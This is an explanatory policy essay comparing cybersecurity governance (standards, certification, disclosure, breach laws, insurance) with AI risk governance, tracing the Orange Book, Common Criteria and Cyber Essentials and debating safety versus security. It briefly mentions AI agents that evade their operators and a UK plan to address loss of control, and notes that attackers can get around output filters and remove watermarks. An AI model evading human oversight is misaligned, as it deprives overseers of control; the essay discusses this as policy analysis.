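# When AI risk can be governed like cybersecurity and when it cannot

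## The claim and the parts of cybersecurity governance

Cybersecurity governance consists of the standards, audits, laws and practices that governments and companies use to protect computer systems from attack. Most of it predates modern AI. Policymakers now often turn to it when they need rules for AI systems, and how well it works depends on the kind of harm they want to prevent.

An intruder who breaks into an AI company's network could copy its best model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model behaves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes theft by outsiders among the dangers that exist before a model reaches the public. Security staff are familiar with this kind of problem and can limit who reaches the file, log every access and pay outsiders to attempt a break-in.

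Suppose an employer's AI tool for screening job applicants rejects women more often than men, even though nobody has hacked it. The tool may have learned the pattern from past hiring decisions, or the employer may be using it for a purpose its developer didn't intend. Before an auditor can test the tool, someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is unacceptable, and people disagree about both.

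The theft is a security risk because the harm comes from someone who deliberately attacks or misuses a system. The hiring tool poses a safety risk, which can arise without an attacker, from design, data, malfunction or ordinary use. In policy debate, "safety" often covers both, and some risks, such as an AI agent that evades its operators, are hard to classify as either.

### The claim

A common claim in AI policy is that the cybersecurity model suits risks like the theft but not risks like the hiring tool. It joins two statements, and either could be true without the other:

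- Where harm comes from an attacker, technical standards, audits, vulnerability disclosure and patching reduce it.
- Where harm comes from design, training data or deployment choices (decisions about where to use an AI system, on whom, and with what human review), the same tools fail.

No single author makes the claim in this form, but parts of it appear in different places, often supported by different reasons. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, describes one sample of opinion in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024). It had received public comments on AI accountability and found three camps among them. Some commenters thought cybersecurity should not be a model for AI. Some thought existing cybersecurity practice could already cover AI, partly because years of legal interpretation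 had made it predictable and because schemes for certifying auditors already existed. Others wanted to extend that practice, for instance with regular audits or rewards for people who find weaknesses in AI systems. NTIA mostly favored extension but warned that AI also needs new approaches. As the agency describes them, the camps disagree about how much of cybersecurity practice can apply to AI and hardly consider whether a risk has an attacker.

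In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, and the technologist Afua Bruce recommend cybersecurity's mix of federal and state rules for AI generally. They name hiring, housing and healthcare among the areas where AI already does damage. Their evidence is that security rules pushed engineers towards better designs, which addresses the fear that regulation stifles innovation. It does not show whether anyone can write a rule for a hiring tool as precisely as a rule for a password system.

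The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raises doubts on that point in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), which comes closest to stating the claim's second half. Private bodies with mostly industry members write most standards. The institute argues that this works well for fairly technical matters such as children's booster seats, where engineers understand the measurements and the tests, but less well when the technical details involve value judgements. For example, whether a dataset is "representative" might be a mathematical, legal or moral question.

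But a booster seat has no attacker either. It protects children from crashes, and a standard for it works because people agree on what a good seat does and can test for it. So the institute's worry is about agreement and measurement, and the absence of an attacker is a poor sign that either is missing. The institute also concedes that ethical questions can sometimes be standardised. It points to the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as suspect when it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

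Serena Oduro, a policy analyst at the research institute Data & Society, rejects the second half outright, arguing in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (2024) that standards can and should cover bias. In July 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on misuse of powerful models that expressly left bias out. But its risk profile for generative AI, published the same month, listed harmful bias among twelve risks and recommended actions such as continuous monitoring for effects on particular groups. So a standards agency can write guidance on bias, though advice to monitor falls short of a test that a product passes or fails. Oduro also complains that NIST cut back the more specific recommendations before the final version.

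Some also doubt the half of the claim about attackers. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned that advanced models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities, that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them, and that such problems "cannot be easily fixed or patched". If that is right, the usual remedy of patching may fail even when an AI system faces an ordinary attacker.

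### The five parts of cybersecurity governance

Cybersecurity governance combines at least five activities, and an AI risk may suit some of them and not others.

Cybersecurity governance starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protection. For years engineers assumed that anyone inside an organisation's network could be trusted. Stewart Gloster and Bruce describe how that assumption failed once cloud computing and remote work gave attackers new ways in, among them stolen passwords and malware hidden in software updates. This change in the threat model led engineers to adopt "zero trust" designs, in which the system trusts no request for access until it has verified who is asking and what they may do.

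Controls are measures that reduce a risk, such as access restrictions or logging. The US Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires federal agencies to map their systems, rate the risks to their data and monitor security continuously. The monitoring is a control, and agencies use the mapping and rating to find where they need others.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. An organisation can do this itself or bring in an outside body. A company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, hires a certification body whose auditors examine how it runs its security. AI developers face less outside assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI systems still rest on tests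 by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. Companies also choose their ISO/IEC 27001 auditors, but an accreditation system vets those auditors, and the federation wants something similar for AI.

Another part of cybersecurity governance is vulnerability disclosure with patching. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Typically, a researcher who finds one reports it to the vendor, and the vendor writes a fix, called a patch. The vulnerability gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared naming scheme, so that everyone who runs the product can tell which weakness the patch fixes. Some vendors also pay researchers "bug bounties" for reporting vulnerabilities. NTIA thought a bounty programme for AI was especially worth considering.

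The last part is incident notification backed by enforcement. California's breach notification law requires companies to tell people when an intruder has taken their personal data, and Stewart Gloster and Bruce credit such laws with making security a design priority rather than an afterthought. Enforcement comes from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers and has brought dozens of cases over data security and privacy. According to NTIA, the resulting orders have required businesses to set up security programmes and, in many cases, to undergo outside audits.

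People who propose copying cybersecurity can easily leave out enforcement, because standards and bug bounties are more visible. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), uses the history of factory law to argue that laws need expert institutions behind them. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed inspectors to enforce them, and even then it began with four for thousands of mills.

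### Kinds of standard, and how they come to bind

People use the word "standard" for several different things. A technical standard is a published, agreed specification of how a product must perform or how testers must examine it. The US federal standard for booster seats, for example, runs to more than 18,000 words, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that it specifies the water temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for security and ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. A company can fully meet a management-system standard and still sell a poor product, because the auditor examines the company's procedures and may never test the product.

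A harmonised standard is both a technical and a legal instrument in the EU. The European Commission requests it, European standards bodies write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows it then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Firms may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show that they comply in another way.

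Most standards begin as voluntary documents. Several things can turn them into obligations:

- Contracts. A bank can refuse to sign with a software supplier that lacks an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and the supplier then has little real choice.
- Procurement. Governments can make a standard a condition of selling to them. US government purchasing helped to spread zero trust designs in this way.
- Law. Legislators can write a standard into law, as the United States did for booster seats. Regulators can also refer to a private body's standard, as the US workplace safety agency often does.
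- Courts. Judges can treat a standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A company's own words can bind it too: the FTC has accused firms of deception when they promised industry-standard security and failed to provide it.

Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, and the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a company could comply with AI standards and still be liable for discrimination. Compliance may still give the company some protection. The institute draws a comparison with medicine, where expert witnesses and drug regulators fill the gaps that standards leave.

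### Why the question matters now

In 2025 two governments renamed their AI institutes, and may also have changed their purpose. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle said in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name described what the team had always put first, and that other parts of the department dealt with bias, through a research competition on fairness and work on AI assurance.

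The institute had a broader remit when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, its brief ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the newspaper that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. Brad Carson, who leads the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to separating safety from security, which he said "go hand in hand", according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

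In the US, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would help industry develop voluntary standards and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that both governments now focus research on threats to the state, and that bias, one of the best-documented harms of AI, does not count as such a threat.

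Neither government strictly separated risks that involve an attacker from those that don't. Kyle's statement to Parliament also warned of dangers from "the models themselves", without a malicious user, and gave the Security Institute a role in addressing them. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to address loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report near misses. Britain may therefore use a cybersecurity law for a risk that needs no attacker, while bias, which also needs none, stays outside its Security Institute's remit. Severity and national security seem to explain that choice better than any view about what standards can do.

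The institutes have little power to enforce anything. The British institute cannot compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It is working on best practice that could later feed into formal technical standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that by November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

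### Five questions to ask of an AI risk

The booster seat shows that standards can work without an attacker, and Khlaaf's warning suggests that an attacker can make them less effective. Five questions give a better test of whether the cybersecurity model fits a given AI risk.

1. Is there an attacker? If there is, defenders can build a threat model and choose controls to match. If not, they need some other account of how the harm comes about.
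2. Can anyone state a requirement precisely enough to test? "Encrypt the file" passes easily. "Use representative data" needs a good deal more work.
3. Can an outsider check that the company has met it? An auditor needs access to the system, a method, and enough independence to report a failure.
4. Does meeting the requirement reduce harm? Certified companies still suffer breaches, so even in cybersecurity this is a matter for evidence.
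5. Can the developer repair faults that come to light after release? A patch can close the hole a thief came through, but the thief keeps the weights. A retrained hiring tool may treat the next applicants fairly and does nothing for those the employer has already turned away.

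## How well standards have worked in cybersecurity

Governments have graded the security of computer products since the 1980s, so if standards reduce harm from attackers anywhere, they should do so in cybersecurity. The record is mixed. Short lists of specific controls seem to stop many common attacks, though the most quoted figures probably overstate the effect. Certifying a whole product or company as secure has worked much less well. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a history written for Microsoft, Baker calls setting security standards and testing against them "at best a partial success", but still the closest thing to an answer.

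### The Orange Book

Computers needed little protection while each one sat in a locked room. That changed in the 1960s with time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once. The US military wanted to keep secret data on machines that people without security clearance also used, but an expert panel warned in 1970 that existing technology could not keep the data from those users. The Defense Department spent much of the decade paying contractors to build secure systems, then decided instead to grade the products that computer companies were already selling.

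The grading scheme appeared in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives an insider's account, having reviewed the text before publication and later run Microsoft's programme for developing secure software. His figures show how many evaluations each class attracted, including repeat evaluations of new versions:

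| Class | Name | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | 4 |

In the C classes, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce "mandatory" security. Each file carried a label such as Secret, and the system kept out anyone without the matching clearance, even if the file's owner wanted to let them in. The higher classes required stronger evidence that the design was sound.

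Under the Orange Book, companies were expected to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then do the serious work at B2 and above. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or above, mainly because so few customers wanted the products. Commercial buyers had no use for mandatory controls, and in a navy experiment, a message system built on them proved almost unusable. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. By then the government had lowered its goal with "C2 by '92", a late-1980s campaign backed by a 1987 rule requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems.

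Evaluation was also slow and contentious. Evaluators from a centre at the National Security Agency and from government-funded research bodies decided whether each product met its class. They and the vendors could disagree about what the criteria meant, even though vendors had discussed them with the people who wrote them for years and thought they understood the wording. C2, for example, required access controls on "named objects", but nobody had settled whether these included the channels through which running programs exchange messages. The centre opened an online forum for such questions in 1985, and it had more than 2,500 entries by 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also asked for design documents that the Orange Book did not require at the lower classes, and vendors hired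 people to write documents that their own engineers never used.

A rating could therefore arrive late in a product's life. Microsoft announced a C2 rating for Windows NT 4.0 in December 1999 (Microsoft, 1999), more than three years after the system went on sale and about ten weeks before its successor went on sale.

Lipner gives the Orange Book some credit because most major vendors sought C2 ratings and the features that C2 required are now common. But he leaves open whether vendors would have added those features anyway, and he judges that the costs outweighed the benefits. The disputes over what the Orange Book required also bear on whether anyone can state a testable requirement. Experts wrote it on a technical subject with an attacker in mind, and its evaluators still argued over its requirements for fifteen years.

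### The Common Criteria

Other countries had meanwhile built their own schemes, so a vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its product evaluated twice. In 1999, governments agreed on a single replacement, the Common Criteria. By 2015, seventeen countries were running evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the Common Criteria certification process. The vendor writes a "security target", which sets out the product's security features and the claims the evaluation will test. A private laboratory checks the evidence, and a government body issues the certificate. The vendor also picks one of seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims. Buyers can easily mistake this level for a measure of how secure the product is. A version of Windows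 certified at EAL4 in the early 2000s, for instance, had passed on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

Buyers and vendors complained about the delay and the cost. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes for Congress, criticised the body running the American scheme for offering no evidence that evaluation made products more secure. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) quotes a Cisco manager who said the process should take at most six months but commonly took 10 to 18 months, by which time a product could be obsolete. A director at the security company Symantec said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), "We're just going through the motions." Vendors have an interest in cheaper testing, but security experts in the same article were just as scathing.

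The laboratories had a conflict of interest too. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory risks losing customers. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence for poor work. They also examined the terminals on which shoppers type their card PINs. On one, the Ingenico i3300, a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs. Its sellers advertised that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had tested it, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work.

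Even a rigorous evaluation can miss flaws outside its scope. The IBM 4758, a device that guards banks' cryptographic keys, held the top rating under FIPS 140, a related US standard. It had tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to protect it from physical attack. But the evaluation left out the banking software that ran on the device. The software blocked users from exporting a strong key encrypted with a weak one, since anyone can crack a weak key by trying every possibility. But it let them join two weak keys and treat the pair as a strong key. An attacker could crack each half separately, which took about two days in 2001, then export the bank's keys encrypted with the pair and read them all without opening the device.

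*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence than single cases because it used software to match 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. It found vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, and about 41% of those vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. The correlation between a product's assurance level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Higher levels require more thorough checking, so the study found no sign that such checking produced safer products.

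Products certified at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28. The correlation was slightly stronger, around −0.35, for some of the individual requirements that make up a level, including close control over versions and changes to the product, analysis of its vulnerabilities, and wide test coverage. Janovsky and colleagues call these relationships strong, though most statisticians would call them modest. The study compares certified products only with one another, so it cannot show whether a certified product is safer than an uncertified one. It leaves out smart cards because their makers seldom report flaws to the database.

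One of the worst failures involved smart cards. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw that let attackers work out the secret keys produced by some certified chips. Estonia's national identity cards used one of these chips. All EU governments received a warning in June, but it named a company that built products around the chips rather than their manufacturer. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were at risk until September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use them to vote online.

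From the late 1990s, researchers who hunted for flaws in commercial software showed, in Lipner's account, that evaluated products held up no better under attack than others. The scheme's members eventually decided that detailed examination backed by extensive design documents brought no benefit. They moved to narrow specifications of particular features, each with a test to show that the feature works. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, was not worth its cost.

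### Standards for companies

Other standards apply to the organisation that runs the computers. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds businesses that handle card payments, through their contracts with banks and card companies. Its rules are fairly specific, such as those on encrypting card numbers and limiting who can see them.

Businesses struggle to keep meeting PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards. Verizon, whose consultants assess companies against the standard, reported that about 55% of organisations were fully compliant at interim checks in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. By mid-December, thieves who had got in with a contractor's stolen login had taken the details of about 40 million cards. Defenders of the standard say investigators usually find that a breached company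 had stopped complying. They may be right, but anyone who searches a large network after a breach is likely to find some lapse, and a certificate does little for customers if the company stops complying after the audit.

ISO/IEC 27001 is harder to judge by results, and there is little evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Each company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover and chooses controls based on its own risk assessment, so two certified companies may have quite different protection. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary US guide, also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and NTIA found that its use varies across organisations and industries. The law can still reward companies for adopting it. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) notes that an Ohio statute favours businesses that implement suitable controls, which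 include the framework.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme takes nearly the opposite approach. Government security specialists had investigated attacks on several large organisations and found that capable attackers had used quite ordinary techniques. Anne W, who heads industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. A company answers questions about them and an assessor reviews the answers. The higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the company's systems.

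The government has figures that appear to show Cyber Essentials works well. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The company that provides the scheme's free insurance later put the figure at 92%. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could "now prove" that the scheme works.

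The lower rate of insurance claims among certified companies may reflect which companies seek certification. Those companies probably take more care than others, and might have made fewer claims even without a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting raised this possibility after certified organisations said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. However, organisations most often seek certification because customers or contracts require it, so many were not acting out of caution. Companies that win such contracts may still differ from the rest in other ways. The free insurance also covers only organisations with a turnover below £20 million and pays out at most £25,000, so its claims data are weak evidence about large companies or large losses.

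A better test would follow companies from before certification until at least a year afterwards. Pye Tait Consulting considered this but chose a quicker design, surveying 606 current and former members and 516 organisations that had never joined. The surveys mostly asked people what they thought and did not try to count successful attacks, which companies may not notice or admit to. About 82% of members were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Clark also said that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require those suppliers to join. The survey, published the same day, gives that claim little support. Of 315 respondents who used the scheme to manage such risks, 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% had not, and the rest couldn't tell.

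More direct evidence on the controls comes from a 2015 study, cited by Pye Tait Consulting, which found that the five controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. Without the controls, none were dealt with. This result applies to properly installed controls, and real companies will fall short of it. Still, it makes a large effect on common attacks believable, even if 92% is too high.

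The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or less than 1%, have joined the scheme. Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI told the outlet that with so few members it was hard to say whether the scheme was value for money. He also complained that the government had offered plenty of incentives but no penalties.

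### Laws that make companies admit breaches

Breach-notification laws let companies choose their own security but require them to tell people when their data is exposed. California passed the first in the United States in 2002, after a break-in at a state data centre exposed information about thousands of state employees. Other states followed at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

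In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti examined whether state data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft. Using identity theft reports made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009, they compared states before and after each law took effect, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. Their design is stronger than the Cyber Essentials comparison because a state's law covers people whether or not they are careful. However, people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to spot and report identity theft, which would hide some of the benefit.

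A 6% cut is modest for laws that Stewart Gloster and Bruce credit with making security a design priority. Notification also enabled people to sue companies that had lost their data, which legislators may not have planned. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 survey in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Companies wanted insurance against these lawsuits, and a new industry developed to sell it.

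### Why cyber insurance did little for security

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to ask how the market for cyber insurance could grow faster. Officials hoped insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety, where building owners install sprinklers and smoke detectors to get fire insurance. Insurers would learn from past claims which controls worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They could also update their terms every year, much faster than a government could change its rules.

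The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, argue that it did little to improve security. Insurers lacked good data on losses because companies had to report only certain incidents, chiefly breaches of personal information. Some insurers avoided recording the details of claims because people suing their customers might obtain the records. The data also went out of date quickly. A wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020 and forced them to raise premiums sharply.

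Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Inspecting a large company's network properly takes time and expertise, so most relied on long questionnaires. But a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it requires a second login step even if a few forgotten accounts are exempt. Because insurers couldn't trust the answers, most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid much the same as before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* likewise found that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure for verification.

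Insurers also worried that a single flaw could hit many customers at once, because companies everywhere use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Unlike a hurricane, which strikes one region, a flaw in Windows could bring claims from around the world. Many insurers responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and limiting how much cover they sold.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) normal practice. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes demand it, but say they struggle to check that customers have set it up properly and kept it on. Both accounts can be true, because insurers could make one well-known control a condition of cover even though they could not price a company's security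 as a whole. The Cyber Essentials figures suggest that a certificate for a few checked controls might have helped them to price it, at least for small companies.

Schwarcz and Wolff take the history of cybersecurity as a warning against relying on liability and insurance to make AI safer. They favour rules that apply before harm occurs, and early reporting of incidents. Congress did not pass a general incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, two decades after California passed its data breach notification law.

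### What the more successful standards had in common

The standards with better track records require something narrow that an outsider can check. For example, an assessor can find out in minutes whether a laptop has the latest security update. The members of the Common Criteria likewise replaced broad examinations with tests of particular features.

Shared technical protocols are narrower still, and are partly self-enforcing. Transport Layer Security (TLS), for example, specifies how a browser and a website set up an encrypted connection. If one side departs from the specification, the connection usually fails, so someone notices without an audit. Researchers have found serious flaws in TLS, but because everyone uses the same protocol, a corrected version can protect many people.

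Outsiders can also often establish whether a company lost people's data and whether it told them. Regulators can therefore enforce a duty to disclose without knowing which controls work best.

Certifying a whole product or company requires a much larger judgement. An assessor can confirm that a device resists drilling, but not that nobody will find another way in. Scope, cost and the vendor's choice of laboratory also push assessors towards the parts that are easiest to examine. Target's certificate also covered a network that changed every day and that outside contractors could enter.

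Even good security requirements need an organisation to check and enforce them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared the leadership, requirements, verification and enforcement of seven US schemes that oblige companies to follow security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Where any of these four was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained. The comparison covers whether companies adopted safeguards, but not how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

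### Attackers adapt to the standard

Security standards would still have problems even if every assessor were competent and honest, because attackers adapt to them. Engineers who write a standard for children's car seats can rely on the physics of a crash to stay the same, so a seat that protects a child in this year's test will protect a child in the same crash ten years from now. But attackers can read a published security standard, see what most companies will defend, and look for a way around it. The more widely companies follow the standard, the more an attacker gains from getting around it.

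Attackers adapt, which weakens the evidence on which standards depend. Last year's break-ins are a less reliable guide to next year's than crash statistics are to future crashes, because attackers have since learned to avoid some of the defences. A certificate can also lose its value even though the product hasn't changed. Murdoch and colleagues proposed that card terminals should need recertification whenever criminals become more capable. Existing terminal certificates do expire, but usually after the manufacturer has stopped selling the model.

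Attackers don't always adapt, though. Cyber Essentials has kept its original five basic controls for a decade because, Anne W writes, even sophisticated attackers still exploit basic weaknesses. New methods cost money, and most criminals have no reason to pay for them while easy targets remain. There are plenty of these, since fewer than 1% of British organisations are certified. Part of the scheme's apparent success may therefore come from criminals moving on to less protected organisations, in which case certification protects its holders more than it reduces crime nationally. If most organisations joined, attackers would have to work harder, but they would also have more reason to develop methods that the five controls don't stop.

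Some controls also hold up better than others when attackers adapt. An attacker who knows exactly how a sound encryption method works still cannot read the data without the key, but a filter that looks for known malicious software fails once the attacker changes the software. This difference matters for standards on protecting AI systems from attack, because some of the defences are more like the filter.

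Companies also adapt to standards, even when there is no attacker. Vendors chose lenient laboratories, left awkward software out of the evaluation and wrote documents solely for evaluators. A company selling a hiring tool would have the same reasons to choose a lenient auditor and a narrow test.

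## Deciding whether an AI risk has an attacker

Two identical injuries can have quite different causes. A driverless car may hit a pedestrian because a hacker interfered with its navigation or because its cameras failed in the rain, and nobody can tell which from the injury alone. To decide whether a risk has an attacker, an investigator has to work backwards from the harm, in three steps:

1. Name the harm. Say who gets hurt and how. "Bias" is too vague to trace to a cause, but "the tool rejects qualified women" is specific enough.
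2. Trace the cause. Work back to the decisions and events without which the harm would not have happened.
3. Ask whether it would still happen if nobody meant any harm. "Nobody" covers customers, employees and suppliers as well as outsiders.

If stopping every attacker would eliminate the harm, the risk has an attacker, and a threat model is a sensible place to start. If the harm would continue, a company needs more than defenses against attackers to prevent it. Some faults do a little harm by accident and much more when an attacker exploits them. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker may be able to trigger at will a failure that would otherwise occur once in a million uses. A fault like that needs to be treated as both an accident risk and an attack risk.

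### Four causes of harm

An AI harm can come from an attacker, from the system's design, from its training data or from a deployment choice. The same collision could have any of the four causes:

| Cause | How the car comes to hit the pedestrian | Would it happen if nobody meant harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A hacker sends false GPS signals that steer the car off its route | No |
| Design | The developer chose sensors that cannot see through heavy rain | Yes |
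| Training data | The training footage showed very few wheelchair users, and the car fails to recognise one | Yes |
| Deployment choice | A taxi company tests the car only in dry weather, then runs it through a snowy winter | Yes |

The second step needs some care because the same failure can have different causes. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use a sudden downpour as an example of a safety problem in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. But a self-driving car that crashes in the rain could have been trained on footage with too little rain, or it could have poor sensors, which more footage won't fix.

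Many harms also have more than one cause, and an investigator who stops at the first may overlook the person best placed to prevent the harm. For example, several lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The false citations resulted from how the model works, and they reached a judge because the lawyers chose not to check them. Either the developer or the lawyers could have prevented the harm, so a regulator could reasonably make demands of both.

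### The case for separating safety from security

Lin and colleagues, computer scientists at Ohio State University, want to sort AI risks by intent, mainly because a good defence against accidents can be useless against an attacker. They define AI security as resistance to deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. But anyone can calculate a checksum, so Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, can alter the message and send it with a matching checksum without Bob noticing. To stop Eve, Alice and Bob have to calculate the number with a secret key that she doesn't have.

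The authors see similar differences in policy, where they associate safety rules with testing before a system goes into use, and security rules with cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a scientific review with British government support, counts preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" as part of safety. They argue that when one word covers both kinds of risk, lawmakers and funders may choose remedies that don't suit the risk.

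Qi and colleagues explain that engineers also measure the risks of accidents and attacks differently. Accidents happen at fairly steady rates, so engineers can estimate those rates from past data and try to reduce the average harm. Because attackers adapt, engineers who defend against them try instead to limit the worst harm anyone could cause. A filter on a chatbot's answers may prevent most accidental harm but do little to limit the worst harm if a determined attacker can get around it.

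Watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, have the same weakness. They help ordinary people recognise AI-generated material, but a forger who knows the system well enough can remove them. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers write watermarking laws suited to helping ordinary people and then expect those laws to work against forgers.

Separating safety from security has helped in diplomacy too. When the United States considered helping other countries protect their nuclear plants and weapons, it found safety technology easier to share than security technology, because sharing security technology could have revealed weak points in its own systems.

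### The case for handling them together

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security differently. They use "safety" for harm that a system does to the world and "security" for harm that others do to the system. Under these definitions, security and safety failures are often stages of one event. If a hacker takes control of a car and the car then hits someone, the takeover is a security failure and the collision is a safety failure. A team that thinks only about accidents will miss the hacker's takeover.

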